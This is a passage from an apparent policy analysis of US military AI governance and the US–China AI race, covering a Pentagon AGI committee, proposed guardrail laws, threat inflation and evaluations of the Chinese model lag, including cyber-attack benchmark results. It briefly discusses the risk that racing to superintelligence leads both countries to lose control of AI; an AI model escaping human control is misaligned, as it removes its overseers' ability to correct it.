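- Write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and for reducing their risks.
- Forecast the development of AI models and the technologies behind them, from AI agents to new chip designs.
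- Assess where adversaries are heading in technology, operations and doctrine, including any pursuit of AGI.
- Analyze how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks could affect future commanders.
- Develop a strategy for adoption and oversight, including guardrails, ways for humans to override AI, resource needs and measurable goals.
- Analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defenses against it.

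The guardrails in the fifth duty must keep "appropriate human decision making" in place, but only "to the extent practical". That leaves the committee to decide how much human control is practical, which is much of what the two sides in Washington are arguing about.

The law names thirteen officials as members of the committee. Its co-chairs are the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The others are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the undersecretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. The list leaves out the undersecretary for policy, who helps approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Both would be useful because the committee's first task is a policy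 on evaluation. Hegseth can add representatives from their offices.

He had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026, and it must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must submit a report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and he must publish the unclassified part. Section 1535 expires on December 31, 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues, who write for the Institute for Law & AI, doubt that these requirements are strong enough. The committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members have no staff and little spare time, so they could hand the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the harder disagreements. The committee would then have nothing else to deliver for most of 2027. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress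 on the milestones of its model-assessment team, but the Pentagon has no such duty for this committee. Still, Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, and they think pressure from even a few members of Congress could help.

The lack of money is striking given that the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget proposal included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a figure reported in Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026).

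It is not publicly known whether the committee has met. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that Hegseth had established it, and nothing made public since then appears to show whether he has. Stanley, who is a member by law, did not mention the committee in his written testimony on May 14, six weeks after the deadline, although he described the Pentagon's AI plans at length. The lack of public information proves little, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee or its meetings. The report due in January will be the first real evidence.

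Other efforts have followed. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the chief digital and AI officer a standing duty to prepare the Pentagon for AGI, which would at least place the work in an office that has staff. According to Stan (2026), Trump named four officials in the fall to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that has no statutory authority.

By November, the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). Some experts told him the term was more aspirational than accurate. If officials call every system "super intelligence," they cannot use the term to decide when a rule for advanced AI should take effect, and Congress has not defined AGI either. Thresholds based on measured performance, as CNAS recommends, would avoid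 this problem.

### Senator Banks's letter

Jim Banks, the Republican senator who wants a "red line" against selling China any AI chips, is also one of the committee's main supporters in Congress. Banks wrote in a March 3 letter to Hegseth that DeepSeek had "caught much of our national security community by surprise" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wanted the committee to help prevent another surprise, and he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

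Banks suggested six areas of work. The first, China's progress, covers which companies and scientists matter most, how well the United States can predict what Chinese models will do before their release, and how large the Pentagon thinks the gap is. The second is how Chinese leaders and scientists view advanced AI. The third is whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country gains a lasting lead, and the fourth is how Chinese developers handle security. The last two are how China might sabotage American AI development, and whether the United States could detect secret Chinese data centers from signs such as power use, cooling and the movement of chips.

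These are good questions, and honest answers would weaken step three of the argument because fewer Chinese advances would surprise the United States. But they would have little effect on step five. Banks did not ask what tests an American system should pass before soldiers use it, or which decisions should stay with humans, though both fall within the committee's duties. His version of the case prepares the United States for what China might do but does little to address how the Pentagon might behave under pressure.

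Better knowledge of China could also calm Washington. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who also argues for preparation, recalls noticing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during his 2018 New Year speech. Pentagon leaders took it as a very clear sign of the stakes. One book is weak evidence of a country's strategy. CNAS, which examined China's approach in more depth, concluded that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but did not guide the Chinese AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. A committee that answered Banks's second question well might reach a similar view or find grounds for more alarm, and either finding would be more useful than a guess.

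### Limits written into law

Others want Congress to set limits now, without waiting for a committee. In October 2026, Allison McManus argued in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that the fiscal 2027 NDAA should include "robust guardrails". The center, a liberal think tank, wants them to make the Pentagon protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops AI. These are good reasons for guardrails even if China progresses more slowly than Washington fears, so this case does not depend on all six steps.

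Several Democratic senators have proposed specific limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says law should "anticipate future trends" in AI as well as keep pace with them. Her bill would prohibit three Pentagon uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. She argues that some command decisions should stay with humans however good the machines become. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for nuclear launches or domestic surveillance of Americans, and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons.

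Supporters say such rules would help the United States compete. CNAS (2025) called risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it", because it sustains public trust and prevents setbacks. This argument is plausible for the military, where one serious accident could make commanders refuse a whole class of systems. It is more convincing for tests than for bans, since a ban may prevent an accident by giving up a capability the armed forces could have used safely.

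### Whether early rules misfire

A rule set early may fit the wrong technology. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. But in the war against Iran, much of the AI was in software that helped staff plan strikes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, said that planners used to ask such software for a simple way to strike something, but now ask it which weapons to use against which targets and have it build the attack plans. A rule about when a weapon may act on its own does not cover how carefully an officer must check such a plan. Basumallik and colleagues add that technical standards in a statute can quickly become outdated and then be hard to change.

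One proposal is a sunset clause, under which a strict rule would expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. The NDAA makes this practical because Congress writes a new one every year. Congress can also write rules about uses instead of technologies. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons will mean much the same in ten years, even if the models change. But rules that have to cover every future system tend to be vague, as the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" shows, so lawmakers will still have to give up some precision to make a rule last.

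Another objection is that American rules bind only Americans. According to Townhall (2026), a senior defense official told Reuters that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions" and that the Pentagon needs flexible access to AI to keep up with China and Russia. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology competition, complained in its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* that the Pentagon often dwells on risks more than opportunities, and warned that by the end of the decade the US military could be the fourth most powerful entity in America, behind three AI companies.

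This objection is strong against bans but much weaker against tests. If jamming cuts the links between drones and their operators, an army that lets its drones choose targets could have a real advantage over one that does not. But an army that finds the faults in its own targeting software benefits even if its rival never tests anything. Preparation can also save time. Hegseth wants new models in military use within 30 days of their release, which is far easier to do safely if the tests already exist. Supporters look to diplomacy for limits that work only if both sides accept them. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025) recommends starting narrowly, by sharing information with China on AI incidents and good safety practices.

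Opponents of new rules can also argue that existing law is enough. The law of war applies to an attack whether or not AI helped plan it, and the Pentagon must already report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The December 2025 law also requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and explain why.

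Under these duties, Congress mostly learns of the Pentagon's decisions after they are made. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the directive leaves its central phrase undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it "with no vote in Congress". Trump's June order to update the directive within 90 days supports the second point. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires a human to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but not to control it manually, so it can operate autonomously once deployed. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require meaningful human oversight of any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force, and the Senate's draft framework for autonomous weapons would put more detailed rules into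 law.

Congress would still depend on the Pentagon to carry out new laws. Kraus expects that officials who follow Hegseth's memo may give safety less weight than the law's text suggests, even when they apply assessment rules that Congress has already passed. Basumallik and colleagues therefore want Congress to add regular briefings to future AI provisions, so that it learns of such problems in time to correct them.

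## The case that the race story is itself the danger

Supporters of the third position want many of the same rules as supporters of the second, but they think the trouble starts earlier, with the belief that the United States and China are racing. As they see it, Americans who believe this will always find a reason to skip a test, and their haste may convince Beijing that it has to race too. In 2019, before ChatGPT, *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of AI ethics guidelines, warned that a race for the best AI, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions less likely.

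Most of these critics write about a race to AGI or to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). They write much less about drones and targeting software, so only part of their case applies to military AI.

### Whether there is a race at all

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the firmest in denying that a race exists. In his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he argues that the idea of the United States and China racing to dominate the world began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He reasons that a race takes at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he and Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI,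 argue that the real race to AGI is among American companies, which point to China to justify it. They accept that the two countries will remain rivals in AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that people in Washington understand the stakes so differently. Some want to reach superintelligence first because they expect it to bring lasting dominance. Others think this is fantasy but support some of the same measures because they want to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could destroy.

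In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, leaves open whether "race" is the right word and asks whether a country that believes in the race would gain by dropping its rules. He calls the belief that dropping them would help the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". This works only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than the haste takes away.

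Abiri's evidence is strongest for the first condition. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, published research and researchers changing employers. Users' votes on chat answers are a poor guide to military usefulness, but the later estimates of a three-to-seven-month lag also suggest that leads are short. According to a Lowy Institute article, if American labs reached superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, just as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself.

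He has less evidence for the second condition. Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation, as he acknowledges, concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules had little effect on competitiveness, but a carmaker cutting emissions is only loosely comparable to an AI company testing a model for dangerous abilities. On the third condition, he argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks and misinformation easier in the near term, bioweapons easier later, and AGI harder to control eventually. The paper's title refers to the way both countries become less safe if each drops safeguards because the other might.

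Abiri writes about civilian rules, such as licensing and disclosure, but his conditions also apply to Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. Pentagon officials have offered evidence that adopting AI saves time, but much less evidence about how long an American lead would last or how much time the tests take.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the newest of these works, takes a position between the other two. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and China does not act in public as though it wants to get there first. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. But they think American talk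 of a race could provoke China into one, and they see three risks if that happens.

- The United States could lose.
- The race could lead to war, because AI is hard to count and each side might overestimate its chances. A state that expected to fall permanently behind might also attack first.
- Both countries could lose control of the AI, since building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely.

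Rendall and colleagues themselves have doubts about the second risk, because they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research unless the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The third risk is the most speculative, because it assumes that superintelligence is possible and that its goals could differ from those of its makers. It is also the only one of the three that both countries have the same interest in avoiding, since neither would benefit if the other lost control.

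Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence defeats itself. If superintelligence gave its owner decisive power, rivals would have strong reason to stop its development by force, and developers to cut corners. A congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, but by January 2025 Katzke and Futerman saw little influence on military or industrial policy, which is awkward for other critics. Most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, a much older and more modest aim.

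### How talk of a race could start one

The race story's first effect is on domestic arguments about regulating AI. A rule that delays a new model by three months may seem acceptable until someone says that China will use those months to pull ahead. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A year earlier, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". These examples don't show whether the story changed any particular decision.

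Some of those who warn about China also stand to gain from the US response. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company had a $249 million deal with the Pentagon. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

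The OpenAI case is the most damaging, since an official who heard the claim did not believe it. Wang's warning and contract show only that he had an interest, which he never hid. Transformer is not neutral either. Its article is based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently support his view. The article also discloses that the magazine's main funder had paid for some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

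Critics think the race story then changes behavior in China. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one remark, but it describes a plausible way for American rhetoric to strengthen the Chinese officials who care least about safety.

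The best evidence that Washington can draw Beijing into a contest comes from computer chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on April 16, 2026 that two rounds of American export controls, one under the first Trump administration and another that began in October 2022, had "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) reports that domestic companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips by 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 percent of that market before 2023. Chan compares the Chinese chip program to the Manhattan Project. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls push a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

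Chips are an imperfect example, however, because Beijing was reacting to the loss of products it needed, which is a much stronger provocation than speeches about winning. China had also planned since 2014 to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, so American pressure sped up its pursuit of a goal it already had.

### Threat inflation

Political scientists call it threat inflation when public claims make a danger seem larger or more urgent than a disinterested observer would judge it from the same evidence. A standard example is the missile gap, a nonexistent Soviet lead that Americans feared around 1960. Research has identified several conditions that make threat inflation likely.

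The political scientist Jack Snyder studied cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to the technology industry's lobbying. A few organizations gain a great deal from such policies, while the costs are spread over taxpayers who have little reason to organize.

Secrecy can also help officials exaggerate a threat. In a 2004 study of how the Bush administration made its case for invading Iraq, Chaim Kaufmann argued that control of intelligence let officials release what supported their claims and kept opponents from checking the rest. Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, whom Abiri cites, found that common biases in judgment mostly favor hawkish conclusions. For example, people tend to blame a rival's hostile acts on the rival's character but their own on circumstances.

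Military AI meets all of these conditions. Intelligence on Chinese systems is mostly secret, and a handful of companies know the most about what frontier models can do. Several of those companies sell to the Pentagon. The people making the claims may also believe them, since someone who works on a technology every day can easily overrate it.

But some companies profit from making the threat look smaller. Nvidia earns money when Washington considers its chips safe to sell to China, and it has called export controls "misguided". Anthropic wants tighter controls. Both companies have presented their preferred policy as the way for America to lead, so the race story can support opposite decisions. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, observes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that concern around 2021 and 2022 was first about misuse of advanced AI in general and only later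 narrowed to China. The shift could mean the threat was exaggerated, or officials may have learned more about China. A claim from an interested party is worth checking, but the party's interest is not evidence of how large the threat is.

### What China's leaders want from AI

The critics' case depends heavily on Beijing's goals. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI, but he thinks most of the industry is in "several different AI races", for cheaper models, wider use and better robots.

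China's published plans mostly support him. The government's AI Plus initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state also has not gathered the country's compute in one place, as a large government project to build AGI would probably require. China does lead in industrial robots, with 54 percent of the world's installations, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

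The spending gap is also large. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The gap is weaker evidence of China's aims than it looks, because Chinese companies have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, as Chan himself says. Some of them might spend far more if they could. Beijing's plans are better evidence, since Beijing could easily have written AGI into them. A secret program is possible, but it would need a lot of power and many chips, which are hard to hide.

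Other evidence suggests that China is competing too. In 2017, before American fears of losing a race took hold, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Beijing therefore did not need American rhetoric to want to lead. Unlike Ó hÉigeartaigh, Abiri thinks Chinese leaders also treat AI as a zero-sum contest. In 2018, Xi called on China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the party newspaper People's Daily. Chinese regulators also eased draft rules for generative AI in 2023 by dropping a blanket licensing requirement, though they kept strict controls on political content.

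Some of Abiri's other examples are less convincing. A Chinese ambassador who accused "a certain developed country" of "technological hegemony" was complaining about American restrictions, and a country with no wish to race might make the same complaint. None of these statements mentions AGI. Together with the 2030 goal, they fit a government that wants to lead in useful AI and resents being held back.

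Useful AI includes weapons, and Chan says in a single sentence that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for defense and offense. The PLA's doctrine of intelligentization and its requests to vendors do not depend on AGI, so both are compatible with his testimony.

Beijing's view of AGI could also change. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party thought about AI in "a very instrumental way", in terms of its economic, political and social goals. But CNAS found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, and the advisers may change their minds if AGI starts to look closer.

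If Chinese leaders came to expect superintelligence soon, the fear of losing control of it would give them good reason to slow down and negotiate, as the critics hope. But they might also conclude that the Americans must not get it first. A large state budget for AGI or a central pool of compute would be a clear sign that they had chosen to race. Even then, it would be hard to blame American rhetoric, because AI is advancing quickly enough to change their minds without that rhetoric.

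### If China does not want AGI

A supporter of fielding AI faster can accept everything in Chan's testimony and still be alarmed. Drone swarms, targeting software and AI for cyberattacks can kill people or disable a power grid without matching humans at most tasks. Gabbard's warning that China is working toward the ability to seize Taiwan by force does not depend on AGI, and neither does Hegseth's memo, which is mainly about getting today's models into use. Chan's evidence may even strengthen Hegseth's case, because if faster adoption of AI gives a military the advantage in war, a China focused on adoption is a more dangerous rival than one that devotes its chips to the distant goal of AGI.

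A claim can also be true when the person making it stands to gain from it, so it makes sense to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell to Washington. The PLA's requests to vendors are a good example, because Chinese officers wrote them to buy equipment and had no interest in alarming Congress. The requests show that the PLA wants AI for war, which refutes the view that the military rivalry is an American invention, though Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not claim that it is.

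Even if the threat is real, critics can argue that it does not justify every measure proposed in its name. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on Trump's AI plan, according to Transformer, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules and more data centers. Chinese drone swarms are a good reason to build drone defenses, but they have little to do with copyright or with whether California should require safety tests for commercial models. The same reasoning applies within the Pentagon. If China fields better targeting software, American forces need reliable targeting software, and an official who wants to skip testing still has to show that the time saved is worth the faults the tests would have found.

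## How large the gap is and how well it can be known

How much time the United States can spend on tests and rules depends partly on how far ahead it is. "The gap" can mean at least three things: the difference between an American and a Chinese model's scores on the same test, the number of months by which Chinese models trail, or the difference in how far the two armed forces have put AI to use. The first two measure the capability gap, but a small difference in scores can go with a lag of most of a year. There is no good public number for comparing the two countries on the third, the fielding gap.

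### Scores

According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026, and the gap had "effectively closed". This is the most widely quoted figure for the gap. It comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which turns its users' votes into ratings like those of chess players. The Next Web (2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

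The American model leads by 39 points, which means that users should prefer it about 56 times out of 100. This lead is slim, and it reflects only the preferences of people who chat with the models. Expressing it as 2.7 percent of 1,464 means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the lead would become 8.4 percent without any change in the models.

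Other estimates of the gap use different tests, so together they don't show a trend. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. The latest scores are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that combines several tests. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337. Calculated as Stanford did, that is a lead of 9 percent. The change of test probably explains most of the apparent movement in these figures, including the jump from 3 percent in October to 9 percent in December.

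The tests also have faults. Stanford HAI cites a review that found that 42 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of math problems, were invalid. It also cites research suggesting that some companies adapt their models to Arena in ways that raise the models' ratings more than their ability.

### Months

Measuring the gap in months avoids the arbitrary scale of test scores. The lag is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, it found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two averages cover different groups of models, so the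 drop from seven months to four does not prove that China is catching up.

The US government does its own testing at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI 2026). It used a statistical method from school testing, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving a problem is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match.

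CAISI scores models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a problem by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve a problem 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek solves it half the time. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, but the company had chosen tests on which its model did well. On a non-public CAISI test that requires models to rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

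Several later tests measure hacking, which is about as close as public tests come to a military task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both general ability and hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattacks, and in July AISI (2026) reported that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's October model performed comparably to one Anthropic had released in June.

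| Source | Chinese model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
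| AISI, December 8, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 4 months at release |

These estimates of the lag range from three to eight months, although they come from two governments, a research group and a personal website. They agree fairly well, which makes the public models the best-understood part of the competition.

The lag depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, Raschka counted 64 days back to the first American model with the same score. By December 3 the count had risen to 93 simply because 29 days had passed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops, so a witness at a hearing can quote a high or low figure to suit the argument.

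The choice of test matters even more, as tests of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 showed in July. The day after the model's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, which the best models did about 20 times. Both reports can be right, since a model may be excellent at web design and mediocre at breaking into networks, but the ability to break into networks is much more useful to an army.

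A lag also doesn't show where the ability came from. The blog post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, data and staff from what they get out of smuggled chips and distillation of American models. If much of the ability comes from American models, a US slowdown would slow China too, and today's lag would be a poor guide to how much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing. Nobody knows how much comes from each source. Chan told Congress that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations.

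### One model, three gaps

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the measured gap depends on the problems used. On one set of competition mathematics problems in CAISI's test, it got 97 percent right and GPT-5.5 got 100 percent. Both models solved nearly every problem, so these scores hide most of the difference between them. Across all nine sets of problems, DeepSeek was eight months behind.

Suppose the PLA wants to use the model for the work that Maven does for American targeting staff. Maven began in 2017, and nine years later the Pentagon was still making it a permanent part of the budget. A Chinese project that started in 2024 and moved at the same pace would reach that stage in 2033, seven years after the American one. If the PLA learned from American mistakes and needed half the time, it would get there in 2028 or 2029, and the eight months would hardly affect either estimate.

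The start date is invented. The PLA may be ahead in other systems. Chan expects American robot makers to struggle to match China's mass-production capacity, and the factories and suppliers used for robots are also useful for drones.

Each of these gaps supports a different policy. A senator who sees the three-point gap may conclude that the American lead is gone, and that chip controls have either failed or need to be much tighter. The eight-month gap gives defenders a warning period. If an American model learns to break into a certain kind of network, a model that anyone can download will probably be able to do it within a year, so defenders have roughly that long to repair their systems. Supporters of chip controls can also point to the eight months as a lead to protect. But if the gap measured in years is the one that decides wars, the money should go to data, training and testing, and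 the Pentagon gains little by skipping a three-month test to get a slightly better model sooner.

### What is known about the PLA

American intelligence agencies have secret evidence about the PLA's progress, but they publish only general judgments. In their annual threat assessment of March 18, 2026, they ranked China as the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, The Cipher Brief reports. The ranking implies that the United States is still ahead, but the lead could be two months or five years, and Beijing may not meet its 2030 target.

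Outsiders learn more from the PLA's requests to vendors than from speeches, because an officer who writes a request has to describe something a company could deliver. According to CSET's *The AI race* (2026), the roughly 9,000 requests that Probasco and colleagues studied come from open Chinese sources. These requests show that the PLA's interest goes well beyond the drones that appear on television.

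The companies may still have delivered late, badly or not at all. The contract awards that McFaul and colleagues studied are a little closer to actual use, because each one at least had a supplier. Neither collection covers secret purchases, which probably include some of the most advanced systems. Both end in December 2024, three weeks before DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed Washington, so they cover only the period before the PLA could use any of the Chinese models in the table above.

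Evidence from later years is patchy. According to a Foundation for Defense of Democracies analysis cited by The Cipher Brief, the PLA has brought DeepSeek's models into its military health care. Success there would be little evidence of how well the models would work for targeting.

Chinese specialists can be harsher about the PLA than American officials. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare and found concerns about poor military data, weak networks and sensors, and inadequate testing. The PLA's press has complained for about a decade of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their troops or deal with surprises. This gives the PLA a strong reason to want software that helps commanders decide, but those same commanders may be bad at noticing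 when the software is wrong. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it lacks the kind of combat data that Hegseth counts among America's advantages.

Researchers who write such complaints are often asking for money to fix the weaknesses they describe, and party newspapers criticize officers to make them train harder. Chinese writers also use the United States as their standard, and they may overrate American systems just as Americans may overrate Chinese ones.

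### Why the estimates could be wrong

All the lags in the table are measured between released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies also have private models, as Perez pointed out, so whether the lags are too high or too low depends on which country's companies are holding back more.

The tests also leave out most of what makes war difficult. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Aaron Estes, the former defense official, told The Cipher Brief that military AI has to cope with incomplete data, deception and poor communications. A model that writes excellent programs may still mistake a decoy for a missile launcher, and the tests in the table don't measure that kind of error.

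Demonstrations are meant to impress, so they are even less reliable. The Atlas swarm appeared on state television, where producers could leave out failed flights, and some of the drones at Zhuhai were prototypes. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign guests more than once, which helped persuade American analysts that a "bomber gap" was opening. The Pentagon also chooses which successes to describe to Congress, so Chinese analysts who read that targeting work has shrunk from weeks to hours could be similarly misled.

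Many of the people who measure the gap have a stake in the answer. DeepSeek wants customers, and China Daily belongs to a government that wants respect. CAISI's parent agency says CAISI is supposed to help "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so a finding that Chinese models are far behind is convenient for it. There are still good reasons to trust CAISI's results: it chose its tests before it saw the scores, it publishes its method, and the British institute, which has less at stake in an American lead, finds similar lags.

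The fielding gap has no such check. The people who know most about the PLA's systems work for intelligence agencies and armed forces, and they are likely to suffer more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Most of them may be honest, but even a slight preference for caution can change an estimate a lot when the evidence is thin.

### The missile gap

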